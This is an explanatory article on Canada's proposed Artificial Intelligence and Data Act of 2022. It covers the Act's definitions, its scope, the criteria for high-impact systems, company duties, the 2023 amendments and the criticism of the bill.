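# Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as tabled in 2022: high-impact systems, duties and penalties

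## What was the Act, and whom would it have covered?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the first law on artificial intelligence that a Canadian government put before Parliament. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022, but Parliament never passed it. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of their "high-impact" AI systems, given a minister power to order audits and shutdowns, and created a few new crimes. It left the criteria for "high-impact" to later regulations.

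### Bill C-27 and its passage

AIDA was tabled in the House as one of three proposed acts in Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the privacy rules that bind private companies, and the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. Both came from Bill C-11 of November 2020, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. AIDA was new, as Charland, Savoie and van den Berg explain in the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (2022).

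AIDA was Part 3 of the bill and has three Parts of its own. Of its 41 sections, the first four set out the title, definitions, exclusions and purpose. Part 1 of the Act (sections 5 to 37) regulates AI in the private sector. Part 2 (sections 38 to 40) creates crimes, such as knowingly building an AI system with unlawfully obtained personal information. Part 3 (section 41) lets the cabinet choose the day or days on which the provisions take effect. In March 2023, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, published a guide to its plans, the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. The guide allowed at least two years after the bill's final approval for consultation and drafting, so nothing would have taken effect before 2025.

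Opposition members objected to combining AIDA with the privacy statutes in one bill. On 22 November 2022 the member for New Westminster–Burnaby asked the Speaker to split the bill for voting, arguing that AIDA did not directly concern privacy. The government side answered that privacy was the common theme of all three statutes, and that members should weigh the risks of AI to personal information as a whole. On 28 November the Speaker ruled for the objectors because AIDA referred to the privacy statutes only once, to borrow their definition of "personal information" (ruling reproduced in openparliament.ca, 2022). The House would therefore vote twice at second reading, the stage at which members approve a bill in principle and send it to committee.

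On 24 April 2023, the House approved the two privacy statutes by 205 to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112 in separate votes, according to the House of Commons' *Journals* (2023). Splitting the question made almost no difference. One member, Kevin Vuong, supported the privacy parts and opposed AIDA, and the rest of the difference between the tallies came from members who voted only once.

The House industry committee then studied the bill, holding 34 meetings between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), the official record of the bill. On 28 November 2023, the Minister sent the committee a long set of amendments to AIDA. The committee never sent the bill back to the House, and it died when the session ended on 6 January 2025.

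In late 2026 Canada still has no general AI statute. In June 2026 the government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, which would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly" (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). A separate privacy bill, C-36, was at second reading in August (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*). By November, C-34 had reached committee, and the law professor Michael Geist was criticising the government for leaving dozens of the bill's key issues to future regulations (*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Critics had made the same complaint about AIDA.

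### The definitions

A few definitions in sections 2 and 5 of the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) determine whom AIDA would have covered.

An **artificial intelligence system** is a technological system that works "autonomously or partly autonomously" on "data related to human activities". It must use a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning "or another technique" to generate content or to make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The words "or another technique" mean that the list excludes nothing. The mention of content matters more, since it brought chatbots and image generators within the definition five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The real limit is that the data must relate to human activities. On a plain reading, this would exclude a system that sorts ore samples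 from mineral readings alone, though a regulator could probably link most datasets to some human activity. The amendments of November 2023 would have removed this limit. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) proposed to drop both the techniques and the reference to human activities, and to cover any system that uses a model to make inferences and so generates output. That wording followed a new definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

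A **regulated activity** is either of two kinds of work carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. The first is processing data about human activities, or making it available, so that someone can design, develop or use an AI system. The second is designing or developing an AI system, making it available for use, or managing its operations.

A **person responsible** for a system is someone who does the second kind of work in the course of such trade. "Person" includes partnerships, trusts, joint ventures and unincorporated associations, as well as individuals and companies.

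A hiring tool shows how these two definitions differ. A data broker that sells a developer a file of old job applications carries out a regulated activity, so it would have to keep records and, if the file is anonymized, set rules for the anonymization. The broker would not be responsible for the tool, but the developer and the vendor that sells it would be. An employer that runs the tool on its own applicants probably manages its operation and would also be responsible, provided that it does so in the course of trade across a border. Because the list of activities that make someone responsible does not include use alone, a recruiter who only reads the scores would seem to have no duties under Part 1, even though the Act's statement of purpose mentions the "use" of AI systems alongside their design and development.

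According to the Government of Canada's companion document, researchers who publish a model as open-source software would not be making a system available for use, because a model alone is not a complete AI system. Releasing a complete, working high-impact system would count, even if it were free. The Act itself has no exception for open-source software, and a court would have had to decide whether the department's reading was right.

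**Harm** means physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Critics attacked the restriction to individuals. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023), from a coalition of 45 Canadian organisations, argued that AI can also injure groups as groups. Drawing on a brief by the women's legal organisation LEAF, it pointed to language rights, collective privacy and union rights, and proposed adding harm to an "identifiable group". The companion document had already partly addressed this concern by treating harm to many individuals as more severe. That approach works for a faulty credit model that costs ten thousand people money, but does much less for a loss that no single person can show, such as the weakening of a minority language.

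The Act also uses "serious harm" and "material harm" without defining either. Leaving "material harm" undefined matters in practice because a company responsible for a high-impact system would have to notify the Minister of such harm.

**Biased output** is any content, decision, recommendation or prediction that "adversely differentiates" in relation to an individual, directly or indirectly and without justification, on one or more grounds of discrimination prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex, age or disability. The definition exempts output whose purpose and effect are to prevent or reduce a group's disadvantage, so a system that helps an employer recruit more disabled applicants would not count as biased for that reason.

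Whether an output counts as biased then depends largely on the words "without justification". The companion document gives the example of credit. Income correlates with race and gender, but a lender has good reason to consider it, so a difference in lending that results from income could be justified. It would not be justified if the system used proxies for race or gender to judge creditworthiness, or if it amplified the existing correlation. This guidance is sensible enough, but it had no legal force, and the Act left the cabinet to define what counts as justification.

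### What cabinet and the Minister could add

That power is one of many that AIDA would grant to make regulations, which in Canada are binding rules that the cabinet or a minister makes under an existing Act without a further vote in Parliament. Section 36 would let the Governor in Council, which is the cabinet acting formally through the Governor General, decide what justifies differential treatment, what makes harm "material", what criteria make a system high-impact and what risk measures companies must establish. Section 37 would leave more clerical subjects, such as the form of records and the timing of public notices, to the Minister. This would be the Minister of Industry unless the cabinet chose someone else.

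The 2022 text defined fairly precisely what an AI system was and who was responsible for one, but it did not make clear which of those people would have had serious duties.

### The trade-and-commerce limit

The Act refers repeatedly to international and interprovincial trade because of how Canada's constitution divides power. Parliament regulates trade and commerce, while the provinces have authority over "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts and most local business. Courts have long held that Parliament may regulate trade that crosses a provincial or national border, but may not use that power to govern a particular line of business inside one province. Section 4 therefore states the Act's first purpose as regulating international and interprovincial trade in AI systems through common requirements across Canada.

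Suppose that a firm in Winnipeg builds the hiring tool from Manitoba data, runs it on its own machines and sells it only to Manitoba employers with purely local business. Because nobody designs, sells or operates the tool in the course of interprovincial or international trade, Part 1 would not apply, however badly the tool treated applicants. They would have to rely on Manitoba's human rights law. If the firm signed one customer in Saskatchewan, it would be making the tool available in interprovincial trade and would become a person responsible. A developer in California that sells to Canadian employers would also be a person responsible, because its trade is international.

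A harder and more likely case lies between these. The Winnipeg firm sells only in Manitoba, but it licenses its underlying model from California and rents servers in Virginia. It arguably "develops" its tool in the course of international trade, since it cannot build the tool without imported parts, but one could equally argue that the relevant trade is in the finished tool, all of which stays in Manitoba. The tabled text has no test for this. Few commercial AI products are as local as the first example, so the answer would have determined whether the gap in the law was minor or serious.

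The November 2023 amendments would have kept the Act's limit to cross-border trade but changed what it applied to. In the 2022 text, the limit applied to a person's activity. Under a new section 5.1, it would have depended on whether the system, or the machine learning model inside it, was made available or used in cross-border trade. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explained that duties would then begin only once a system or model reached the market or went into use. Under the 2022 text, design and development were themselves regulated activities, so a company could have had duties during research, well before it had anything to sell. The amendments would also have required operators to check that a high-impact system met the Act's standards, even if its builder had been outside the Act. A locally built tool could still have fallen outside the Act, but only while it stayed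 out of cross-border trade.

The crimes in Part 2 of the Act, by contrast, apply to "every person". Sections 38 and 39 contain no reference to trade, because criminal law is a federal subject everywhere in Canada. The Winnipeg firm would have had no duty to assess its tool for bias, but could still have been prosecuted for training it on data the firm knew was stolen.

### Exclusions for government and national security

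Section 3 sets out two exclusions from the Act, which apply to its crimes as well as its regulatory duties. Subsection (1) excludes federal government institutions, as the Privacy Act defines them. Subsection (2) excludes any "product, service or activity" under the direction or control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The cabinet could make regulations adding anyone else in charge of a federal or provincial department or agency to that list.

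The first subsection exempts an institution but not its suppliers. The second exempts the product, so the exemption can extend to a private company that builds it.

The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, which had urged party leaders in March 2023 to vote AIDA down, objected to both exclusions. It argued that leaving out federal institutions could allow abuses like the unlawful use of Clearview AI's facial recognition by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force. It called the second exclusion, which covered private technology made for the security agencies, "completely unacceptable" and asked the committee to strike it because that technology would face no independent oversight under the Act. It added that such technology can leak, and that a company might build a system for a Canadian agency and then sell it in countries with weaker rules. Another commentary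 on the bill, *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, also called for the Act to cover government institutions.

In the guide that accompanied its November 2023 amendments, the government replied that public bodies work in a different legal setting and have stricter human rights obligations under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Federal institutions already followed the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. AIDA would still apply to a private company that made a high-impact system available in cross-border trade for use by police, courts or health authorities.

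This is a decent answer on the first exclusion. Part 1 could have applied to Clearview, a foreign company selling to the RCMP, if its product counted as high-impact, even though the RCMP itself was excluded. The weak point is the directive, which the government can rewrite without Parliament's approval.

The reply hardly addresses the second exclusion. Section 3(2) would have excluded a surveillance tool built under the direction of the signals intelligence agency, even if a private contractor built it. The text does not specify how much direction or control an agency needs to have, so an off-the-shelf product that an agency merely licenses might well have remained covered while a custom-built one did not. None of the November 2023 amendments changed section 3. The cabinet would also have kept its power to extend the exclusion, without a vote in the House, to products under the control of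 the head of the RCMP or of a provincial department.

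## Which AI systems would have counted as high-impact, and who would have decided?

The cabinet would have decided which AI systems counted as high-impact after the Act passed. Section 5(1) of the Government of Canada's tabled text defines a high-impact system as any AI system meeting "the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". Section 36(b) gives the Governor in Council (in practice, the cabinet) the power to establish those criteria. Parliament would have voted on granting this power, but not on the criteria or any later changes to them.

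Section 36 provides that the cabinet "may" make regulations, so the cabinet would have had no duty or deadline to set criteria. The Act gives no example of a high-impact system, no minimum level of harm and no list of factors that the cabinet must consider first.

### What else the Act left to regulations

"High-impact" was the most important term that the Act left open, but there were many others.

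| Section | Who makes the regulations | What they would settle |
|---|---|---|
| 29(4) | Cabinet | The scheme of administrative monetary penalties, from the list of violations to the amounts and any appeals |
| 36 | Cabinet | The criteria for high-impact systems and how to assess a system against them; measures on anonymized data, risk and monitoring; what counts as "justification" for an output that would otherwise be biased; what makes harm "material"; auditors' qualifications; which further bodies may receive information from the Minister |
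| 37 | Minister | Record-keeping; the timing, form and content of public descriptions; notices of material harm; how companies publish information when the Minister orders it |

Two of these powers matter almost as much as the criteria. The cabinet's rules on what counts as "justification" would determine which differences in treatment companies have to prevent, and its rules on what is "material" would determine which harms they have to report. A cabinet could therefore set broad criteria for high-impact systems and still require little of companies, if it accepted many justifications and treated only grave harm as material.

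Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, went through these powers one by one in *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023) and called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque". She also expected some regulations to adopt technical standards written by other bodies, for instance on anonymizing data or on auditors' qualifications. The Digital Governance Council, a Canadian body active in writing such standards, consists mostly of large private companies. Some of the Act's content might then have come from people even further removed from Parliament than the cabinet.

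### What would have applied without criteria

Until the cabinet set criteria, no system would have been high-impact, and the main duties in Part 1 would have applied to nobody. The duties on reducing risks (section 8), monitoring (section 9), public descriptions (section 11) and reporting harm (section 12) covered only high-impact systems. The same limit applied to two of the Minister's powers, to demand additional records when a system could cause harm or biased output (section 14) and to order a company to stop using a dangerous system (section 17). Section 7 would have required everyone responsible for any AI system to assess whether it was high-impact, but without criteria they would have had nothing to assess it against.

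A few provisions do not depend on the term "high-impact". Section 6, on anonymized data, covers any regulated activity, although regulations would have set the details. The crimes in sections 38 and 39 require no regulations. Once section 39 was in force, prosecutors could have charged a company that, without lawful excuse, released a chatbot it knew was likely to cause users serious psychological harm, if the chatbot then caused such harm.

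Section 41 reduces the problem by letting the cabinet choose the starting dates. The cabinet could have brought in the crimes first and held back the duties until the criteria were ready. The Government of Canada's companion document of March 2023 set out six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three more for the first regulations to come into force. The government based its estimate of 2025 at the earliest on those 24 months, counted from the day the bill became law.

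Nothing in the Act would have held the government to this planned timetable. Scassa warned that key parts of the Act might never take effect, citing Canada's 2010 anti-spam law. That law gives people a right to sue, but 12 years later the government had still not drafted the regulations that, according to Scassa, are needed for the right to take effect.

### The argument over a framework law

A law that creates powers and duties in outline and leaves the details to regulations is often called a framework law. Critics of AIDA called the bill "shell legislation".

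The government gave three reasons for this design in the companion document. Regulations could more precisely identify the systems that needed control, they could fit foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act, and the cabinet could update them as the technology changed. The second reason had some force in 2022, when the EU was still negotiating its Act. ISED later observed that countries had not yet agreed on key concepts when the government tabled AIDA. An MP who spoke for the bill quoted Maggie Arai, a policy researcher at the University of Toronto, who described AIDA as "far less prescriptive than the EU AI Act" and said it left room for provincial laws and further federal regulation (speech reproduced in openparliament.ca).

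Ease of updating is the best of the three reasons, since a cabinet can change a regulation much faster than Parliament can pass a bill. But ChatGPT brought the first big change in the technology, and a year later the Minister asked Parliament to write duties for general-purpose systems into the Act itself, even though the cabinet could arguably have covered many of those systems through its criteria.

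Scassa challenged the argument on different grounds. The preamble to Bill C-27 calls for an "agile regulatory framework", but Scassa replied that agility comes from a regulator running supervised trials, measuring the results and adapting. Moving the rules from a statute into regulations involves none of this, and AIDA created no separate regulator to do it.

Members of Parliament had the simpler objection that they could not tell what they were voting on. On 7 March 2023 Elizabeth May, a Green member, complained of "a great deal of tautology" in the bill, quoted the definition of a high-impact system and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (debate reproduced in openparliament.ca). The definition refers to a document outside the Act, so it is not strictly a tautology, but that document still did not exist when the House approved AIDA in principle seven weeks later.

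Barry Sookman (2023), a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, compared AIDA to a box of puzzle pieces that can change shape, with no picture on the lid. After the companion document came out, Sookman (2023), in *AIDA Companion Document*, asked readers to imagine a new Income Tax Act that left a minister to decide who pays tax, what counts as income and which deductions to allow. He asked whether an "Income Tax Companion Document" explaining the general idea would make that acceptable. The comparison is right about the main point, because legislators usually decide for themselves whom a law covers. It is a little unfair, though, because Sookman writes as if the Minister alone would define high-impact systems, while section 36 gives that power to the whole cabinet.

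Scassa gives a good reason to doubt that defining high-impact systems is a technical matter that legislators can sensibly leave to experts. AIDA accepts that AI will do some harm and asks companies to reduce only the harm from high-impact systems, so whoever defines those systems decides how much harm people must put up with for the sake of innovation. The bill would have let the cabinet make that political choice without a vote.

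Companies complained about the uncertainty. *Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, traced much of it to the decision to define both the systems and the measures later. National Magazine's *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI* reported that stakeholders did not know what to expect, and that the bill did not address medium- or low-impact systems. A start-up planning a product in 2022 could not know whether to budget for risk assessments, public descriptions and audits. The two-year timetable would have given it some warning, but only after Parliament had fixed the structure of the law. Sookman made the same point about the promised consultations, which could shape the regulations but not the Act.

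Cabinet could also change the criteria without amending the Act. It could extend them to new systems if it were worried about AI risks, or narrow them until they covered almost nothing if it wanted to attract AI investment.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Commission had already taken a different approach in its 2021 proposal for an AI Act, in which Article 6(2) treats a system as high-risk if Annex III lists it. Sookman noted that the draft covered critical infrastructure, essential public services, law enforcement, migration and the justice system, among other things. The final Act has eight areas, including employment and education, according to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023).

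European legislators could therefore debate each entry before they passed the law, whereas Canadian members of Parliament had no list to debate. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, circulated the proposal as a table with a column for comments beside every provision, and set a deadline of 26 October 2021 for comments on the first 29 articles and four annexes.

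The final EU Act lets the Commission add or change uses on the list, but only within the areas already there and only where the systems pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*). AIDA set no such limits on the cabinet. Tech Policy Press' *How to Fix Canada's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* called the Canadian approach "more principles-based", but AIDA gives the cabinet no principles for choosing criteria. CIPPIC's *Planned Obsolescence*, a report from a public-interest technology law clinic, counted the missing definition among AIDA's most significant shortcomings and urged Canada to follow the EU in writing a more prescriptive law.

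A detailed law can still take years to apply. The EU's rules for the uses listed in Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027, more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

### The companion document's factors

Nine months after tabling AIDA, the government gave its first real indication of what it had in mind. The companion document lists seven considerations as "among the key factors" for deciding whether a system is high-impact:

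- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights, from the system's intended purpose or from unintended consequences
- the severity of the possible harm
- the scale of use
- the nature of any harm that has already happened
- whether people can realistically opt out, for practical or legal reasons
- economic or social imbalances, or the age of the people affected
- how well another law already deals with the risk

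It also describes four kinds of system that interested the government. The first screens people for services or jobs, and includes credit scoring. The second uses biometric data to identify people or infer things about their character, psychology or behaviour. The third can influence behaviour on a large scale, as online recommendation systems do. The fourth is critical to health and safety, and includes self-driving vehicles and software that decides which patients to treat first.

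The factors are sensible, but neither they nor the examples were binding. The government could have dropped any of them without telling Parliament, and the document does not explain how to weigh one factor against another. Sookman called them vague and said they had no legal significance.

### The seven classes of November 2023

In September 2023 the industry committee asked the Minister for draft amendments. In the letter that accompanied them, the Minister acknowledged that the most consistent request from stakeholders and parliamentarians had been for "more clarity in the Bill". ISED's amendments would have replaced the 2022 definition. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded" to fall within a class in a new schedule to the Act. The schedule had seven classes:

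1. Decisions about employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and termination.
2. Decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority.
3. The use of biometric information to identify people, except to confirm the identity of someone who consents, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
4. The moderation or ranking of content on online platforms such as search engines and social media.
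5. Health care and emergency services, except for uses that the Food and Drugs Act already regulates as medical devices.
6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals who are parties to their proceedings.
7. Help for police and other peace officers in enforcing the law.

The companion document's examples settled little. Within eight months, the government had dropped self-driving vehicles from its list and added courts and police.

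The schedule was a real concession, because members would now have voted on a list, but it did not satisfy the critics. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, objected that the classes were very broad and had no threshold of harm. "Services" alone could include insurance, banking and most online business. Sookman also cited a comment by Scassa that the class for courts names a setting rather than a kind of tool. The EU's final Act addresses this problem by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, as Park notes. ISED answered that a low-risk use within a class would need only minimal effort to reduce risk. That would help with the cost of compliance, but the company would still have to go through the process, and regulations would still determine much of what it involved.

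The cabinet would also have kept control of the list. A new section 36.1 would have let it add, change or delete classes by regulation, an arrangement that ISED compared to those in the Hazardous Products Act and the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act. Before making a change, the cabinet would have to consider:

- the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, the economy and society
- the severity and extent of those impacts
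- the circumstances of the people affected
- whether another law already regulates the use adequately

Sookman called this "a significant improvement" but pointed out that the cabinet only had to consider these factors. It could do so and still add a use that another law already regulated well, or delete the employment class. In a June paper, Sookman (2024) still argued that the list gave no clear guidance and that AIDA undermined parliamentary sovereignty.

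### One résumé-screening tool

A useful test case is a company that sells employers across Canada a tool for ranking job applicants by their résumés. The government's companion document mentions one such tool, at a large multinational, that turned out to discriminate against women.

Under the 2022 text, the tool is an AI system and the company is responsible for it, but nobody can tell whether it is high-impact. If the cabinet never sets criteria, or sets criteria that the tool does not meet, the company has no duty under Part 1 to check it for bias.

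Under the factors, the tool very probably qualifies, though the company's lawyer could not be certain. Discrimination is a human rights risk, similar tools have already done harm, and an applicant who refuses the screening usually loses the chance of the job. Scale is less certain, since the customer might be a national retailer or a shop that hires three people a year. Human rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring, which counts against including the tool, although the companion document points out that people may never learn that an AI system treated them unfairly.

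The company's tool would be high-impact under the November 2023 classes because Class 1 covers recruitment and hiring. The company could not avoid this by marketing the tool as a general office aid, because the test is what one may "reasonably" conclude about the intended uses.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. If an employer pastes in 200 résumés and asks for the best ten, the chatbot does the same job as the tool, but its developer may never have intended it for hiring. ISED expected many providers to block high-impact uses of their general-purpose systems. If a provider did not, the classification would depend on whether the developer's or the employer's intention counts, and the amendments do not specify which.

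## What would the companies responsible have had to do?

Sections 6 to 12 contain the Act's standing duties for companies and take up less than two pages of the bill. Most of these duties apply "in accordance with the regulations", so the bill identifies the subject of each duty but contains little detail on how to meet it.

| Section | Who has the duty | When it applies | What they must do | What regulations would add |
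|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Anyone carrying out a regulated activity | They process anonymized data or make it available | Establish measures on anonymizing, using and managing the data | Content of the measures (cabinet) |
| 7 | Person responsible for any AI system | Always | Assess whether the system is high-impact | Criteria and method (cabinet) |
| 8 | Person responsible for a high-impact system | Always | Establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | Content of the measures (cabinet) |
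| 9 | Person responsible for a high-impact system | Always | Establish measures to monitor compliance with the section 8 measures and their effectiveness | Content of the measures (cabinet) |
| 10 | Anyone carrying out a regulated activity | They have a duty under sections 6 to 9 | Keep records of the measures and of the reasons for the classification | Details and any further records (Minister) |
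| 11 | Person who makes a high-impact system available or manages its operation | Always | Publish a plain-language description on a public website | Timing, manner and further content (Minister) |
| 12 | Person responsible for a high-impact system | Its use causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | Notify the Minister as soon as feasible | Meaning of "material" (cabinet); the notice (Minister) |

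### Duties that reach beyond high-impact systems

Sections 6, 7 and 10 could bind a company whose system was not high-impact.

Section 6 covers anonymized information, which the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, the privacy statute in the same bill, would have excluded. As Charland and colleagues explain, that statute defined it as information permanently altered so that nobody can identify a person from it. AIDA uses the term without defining it. Scassa expected the resulting control of such data to be uncertain and incomplete, and noted that AIDA has no rule on the quality of data or their suitability for the purpose. Sookman worried instead that companies would face two conflicting standards for anonymizing the same file.

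Under section 7, a company classifies its own system. It does not have to send the result to anyone or publish it.

Section 10 requires the company to keep written records of these decisions. They must describe "in general terms" its measures on anonymized data, risk and monitoring, and its reasons for deciding that a system is or is not high-impact. A company that decides its system falls outside the criteria must therefore write down why, and that record may be the only evidence that it considered the question. This is a low standard that a page or two could probably meet. Section 10(2) lets the Minister's regulations demand more, such as test results or lists of training data, but only in connection with sections 6 to 9.

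### Duties on high-impact systems alone

Section 8, the central provision of Part 1, requires a company to establish measures against risk but sets no level to which the company must reduce it. It also sets no minimum level of harm. Sookman pointed out that a robot vacuum cleaner could "harm" its owner by knocking over a flower pot. That example matters less than it seems to, because section 8 would apply only if the cabinet's criteria made the vacuum cleaner high-impact.

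The Government of Canada's companion document gives examples of suitable measures at each stage:

- **Design:** deciding whether AI is appropriate for the task at all, and checking for bias in the choice of data.
- **Development:** documenting datasets and models, testing the system, and building in ways for people to oversee it.
- **Making available:** telling users about the system's limits and appropriate uses.
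- **Managing operations:** logging and monitoring output, and intervening when necessary.

The document also states that companies would have to complete the design and development measures before release. Section 8 has no such deadline, so regulations would have had to set one.

Section 9 adds a check on those measures. A company that tells its recruiters to review every automatic rejection must also have a way to find out whether they do so and whether the reviews catch mistakes.

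Section 12 is narrower than section 8 because it requires notice of material harm but does not mention biased output. Scassa, quoted by Sookman, warned that where the Act mentions only harm or only biased output, a judge might presume that Parliament meant only that one. A company that discovered its tool was marking down older applicants might then have to tell the Minister only if the applicants also suffered a material economic or psychological injury. Sookman thought such a gap might be deliberate, because human rights commissions already deal with discrimination. But a commission usually needs someone to complain, and people who never learn of the bias cannot do so.

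### No prior approval, explanation or complaint

The bill would have let a company release a high-impact system without getting government approval, registering the system, submitting its risk assessment or waiting for an inspector. Canada treats medical devices more strictly, since Health Canada assesses them before they reach the market. The amendments of November 2023 would have required a qualified third party to assess a general-purpose system before its first release, but they would not have required government approval either.

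The Act also gave no rights to the people affected by a system. They could not demand an explanation of a decision, file a complaint under the Act or sue for a breach of it. Section 12 notices would go to the Minister, and nobody had to inform the injured person. Scassa attributes this to AIDA being a type of law meant to reduce risk in advance, with redress left to other laws.

One of those laws, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, was in the same bill. Sections 62 and 63 would have given people a right to an explanation of decisions made by automated systems. This would have done little for most job applicants, because the act covered applicants' information mainly at federally regulated businesses such as banks and telecommunications companies. An applicant rejected by a bank's software might have obtained an explanation, but one rejected by a clothing shop's software probably could not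 have. Both could still have complained to a human rights commission if they had reason to suspect discrimination.

### A researcher, a seller and an employer

In the companion document's example, a university researcher publishes a model. Firm A trains the model on its own data, turns it into a high-impact system and sells it to Firm B, which runs it in its business.

In the government's view, the researcher has no duties. Publishing the model is not a commercial activity, and that alone is enough because Part 1 covers only trade. The government also reasons that a model alone is not a complete AI system. This second reason would have mattered more for a company that publishes a model to attract customers, but it is less secure, because the same document counts developing "models used in the system" as part of system development. If a company's published model ended up inside a hiring tool,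 one could argue that the company had helped to develop the tool. Training the model might also have been a regulated activity in its own right if the data related to human activities.

Suppose Firm A's product ranks job applicants by their résumés, and Firm B, a retailer with shops in several provinces, uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. Suppose also that the product is high-impact under the cabinet's criteria.

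Firm A designs and develops the tool and makes it available, and Firm B manages its operation. Both are therefore "responsible" under section 5(2). Each must classify the tool (section 7), establish measures against the risks of its use (section 8), monitor those measures (section 9), keep records (section 10) and notify the Minister of material harm (section 12). Section 6 also applies to either firm if it handles anonymized applications.

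Only section 11 treats the two firms differently. Firm A must explain how the tool "is intended to be used" and what recommendations it is intended to make, while Firm B must explain how the tool is used and what recommendations it does make. Both must describe their mitigation measures. If Firm A sells the ranking as a way to order résumés for a human reader, and Firm B automatically rejects everyone in the bottom half, an applicant who compared the two firms' web pages could see that Firm B had gone beyond the intended use, though Firm B would not have to tell applicants that its page existed.

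If Firm A hosts the tool on its own servers and adjusts the settings for its customers, it probably manages the operation too. It would then have to publish both kinds of description.

### One definition for developers and users

Sookman called the range of people responsible "staggeringly broad" and doubted that all of them could comply. Companies that rent out machine learning over the internet often cannot see what their customers build with it. A firm that sells a specialised tool might have to collect large amounts of its customers' data, including personal information, to assess the risks. Volunteers who write open-source software have no compliance department. Sookman expected companies to respond with contracts and indemnities so burdensome that some partnerships would never form.

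The résumé tool partly supports this objection. Firm A cannot know whether its ranking disadvantages women at Firm B unless Firm B shares its results, and Firm B cannot inspect the old applications used to train the tool. Yet section 8 makes each firm deal with all the risks "that could result from the use of the system". It would help if the two shared some information, since neither could reliably find the bias alone. The objection is stronger for a cloud company with thousands of customers, any of which might use its general text-analysis service to sort résumés.

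The government proposed to divide the duties by role in the regulations. According to the companion document, Firm A would have to test the tool and supply documentation. Firm B would have to check that its use fell within the limits Firm A had documented, monitor the tool and publish a description. If the tool caused harm, Firm B would be liable only for failing in its duties as an operator. A business that designed a system but could not practically monitor it later would have different obligations. Regulators would not expect small firms to have the same procedures as large ones.

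The 2022 text does not contain this division, though it is a reasonable one. Sookman asked whether regulations could create it, given that the definition of a responsible person is "hard coded" in the Act and does not distinguish between roles. The cabinet could probably have prescribed different measures for sellers and operators, because sections 8 and 9 apply in accordance with the regulations, but it is much less clear that it could have excused either group altogether. Section 36, on risk measures, lacks the wording in section 29, on penalties, that lets regulations distinguish between "classes of persons".

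ISED acknowledged in November 2023 that developers feared having to answer for what happened after they released a system. Its amendments would have dropped the concept of a person responsible and written separate duties for each role:

- **The supplier of a model** for use in a high-impact system would have to establish measures on training data and the risk of biased output, and prepare a "model card", a standard summary of information about the model.
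- **Firm A**, before the first sale, would have to assess the effects of intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, establish and test measures against the risks, build in features for human oversight, make sure that the tool worked reliably and write a manual for operators.
- **Firm B** would have to establish and test its own measures, have people oversee the tool, let users give feedback and publish a description. If the tool caused serious harm, or its safeguards against serious harm did not work, Firm B would have to stop using it until it had fixed the problem, and report to the AI and Data Commissioner, the official who would help enforce Part 1.

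These changes would have answered most of Sookman's objection. They would also have changed how the Act treated published models, by giving duties to companies that supplied a model in cross-border trade for use in high-impact systems. The university researcher would probably still have had no duties.

If Firm B had reasonable grounds to believe that Firm A had skipped one of its steps, Firm B would have to ensure that the step was completed. Firm B would not have to audit every product it buys. But if it found a serious omission, such as missing bias tests, it would have to get Firm A to run them, pay someone else to do so or give up the tool.

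Firm A would also no longer have had to publish its description of a high-impact system. The description would have become a manual for its customers, so an applicant could no longer have compared the system's intended use with its actual use. None of the replacement sections mentions anonymized data either, though the new rules on training data might have partly covered it.

### Harm to groups and to society

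Sections 8 and 9 deal only with harm to an individual and with discrimination on prohibited grounds, which critics found too narrow. Scassa argued that the Act favours injuries measurable person by person and overlooks the continued poverty, alienation and disenfranchisement that biased systems can cause across a community. Scassa noted that the government's own directive on automated decisions already covers the rights, health and economic interests of communities. CIPPIC's *The Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2024) asked for the definitions of harm and biased output to include groups and communities, and LEAF wanted duties to mitigate harm to extend beyond high-impact systems. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor, told the industry committee that it was "imperative that this act not overlook collective and group-level harm" (testimony reproduced in openparliament.ca).

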